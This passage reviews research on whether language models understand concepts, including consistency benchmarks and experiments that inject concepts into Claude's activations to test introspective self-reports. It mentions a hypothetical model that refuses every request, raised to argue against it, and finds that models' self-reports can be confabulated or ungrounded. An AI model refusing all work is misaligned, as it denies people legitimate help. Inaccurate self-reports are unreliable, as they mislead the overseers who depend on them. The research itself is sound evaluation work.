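Most of these figures are far below the 2025 figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which both gave inconsistent answers about 30% of the time, but the concepts tested were different. Each model's figures are also based on only a few dozen examples, so the differences between GPT-5 and its successors may be due to chance. Mistral Large classified most of its own non-examples as examples, perhaps because it tends to answer yes.

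Newer models did worse on some other tests. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The fault could lie in either step, because if the rewritten question still contained a correct option, the model was right to choose it.

A model can also be self-consistent without understanding a concept. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get the same answer each time she checks her work, even when it is wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found something similar in medical cases where doctors had confirmed that a model's answer was a mistake. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on ordinary test questions. The study covered only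 ten models, so it is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of being right.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared how two small models described a strategy with how they carried it out in simulated markets where sellers compete by choosing their positions. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but acted on it only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better. In one of five conditions, it described and carried out the correct strategy equally often, in 25.9 per cent of cases. The paper says this closed the gap, but its table gives a gap of 14.8 per cent for that condition, apparently because the model sometimes described the right strategy and played a wrong one, and sometimes did the reverse.

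*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such gaps to the architecture of language models. It argues that a model explains a principle and applies it through separate pathways of pattern completion, with nothing to coordinate them. That might explain why the gaps occur, but they vary widely between models, which suggests that they are not a fixed feature of the architecture.

### Humanity's First Exam

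Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested much more recent models for consistency on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They point out that models still fail some elementary tasks even though AI has helped mathematicians make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. One of the test's 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

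The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations, which change such things as the wording or the objects. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models in several ways, including:

- how often a single answer was right
- how many families a model could solve when it had four attempts
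- how many families it got right on every attempt and every variation

The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time. With four attempts, they could solve every family, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8 per cent of families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model could solve with several attempts and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

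A model that attempts each of a family's four questions four times gives 16 answers. If it had an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did so much more often, so their mistakes must have clustered in certain families. On these figures, a typical top model got about six families in seven entirely right and got about a fifth of its answers wrong in the others. An examiner who asks one question from one of those other families will usually see a right answer, but repeating the question with small changes has a good chance of exposing the weakness.

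The exam is weaker evidence about understanding. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a person who miscounts mugs in a photograph still understands counting. The failure rates also don't represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. They aimed for tasks that most people can do, but even those people may not get a task right 16 times out of 16.

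### A textbook account of introspection

A good answer is especially hard to interpret when an examiner asks a model about itself, because models learn from text full of people describing their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says this gives them "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. A model could apply a textbook account of introspection to its own case, as the biology student applied her lectures to the new bat, without detecting anything inside itself.

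Researchers can check a model's account of itself by comparing it with what the model does. If the model says that it would refuse one request but not another, they can make both requests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as this kind of consistency and argue for training models to have it, which could mean changing either the descriptions or the behaviour to fit the other. They would combine this with ordinary training to prevent trivial solutions, such as a model that refuses every request and says so, which would be consistent but useless.

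An accurate description still doesn't show that a model has introspected. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to say so. He therefore sets four conditions for a model's report to demonstrate introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
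- Internality: the model did not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, instead of just turning an impulse to say "love" into the sentence "I am thinking about love".

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested for grounding by altering the internal states of the company's Claude models. These states, called activations, are large sets of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for "dust", he recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

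With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own answer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

A correct report is therefore fairly strong evidence of an injection. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent and gives a correct report a likelihood ratio of at least 6 or 7. A denial is only weak evidence against an injection, with a ratio of about 0.8, because the model missed most injections.

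Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. To check whether the injected patterns made the model more likely to say yes to anything, he asked it unrelated questions, and its yes answers didn't increase. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18 per cent.

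In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that answer, it accepted the word as intentional. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so knowledge of how people describe their intentions can't explain why the answers differed. The lecturer couldn't make this kind of comparison with the biology student, because nothing in the student's answers about bats depended on whether she was hearing echoes.

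These abilities are unreliable and may depend on narrow mechanisms. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

A model may also notice an injection but invent its content. Lindsey injected random patterns, which had to be much stronger to have any effect, and the model reported a thought in nine of 100 trials. The words it named followed no clear pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later graded detecting a thought and naming it separately, so a model that detects an injected thought but names an unrelated concept gets credit only for detecting it. The prompt also tells the model that half the trials are controls with no injection,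 so its rate of false alarms is essential for judging its successes.

In some of Lindsey's trials, the model also claimed to have an emotional response to the injection. Lindsey could check whether the model had correctly identified the injected concept, but he did not design his experiments to check the claim about emotion. To test that claim in the same way, researchers would first have to know which of the model's internal states would be an emotional response.
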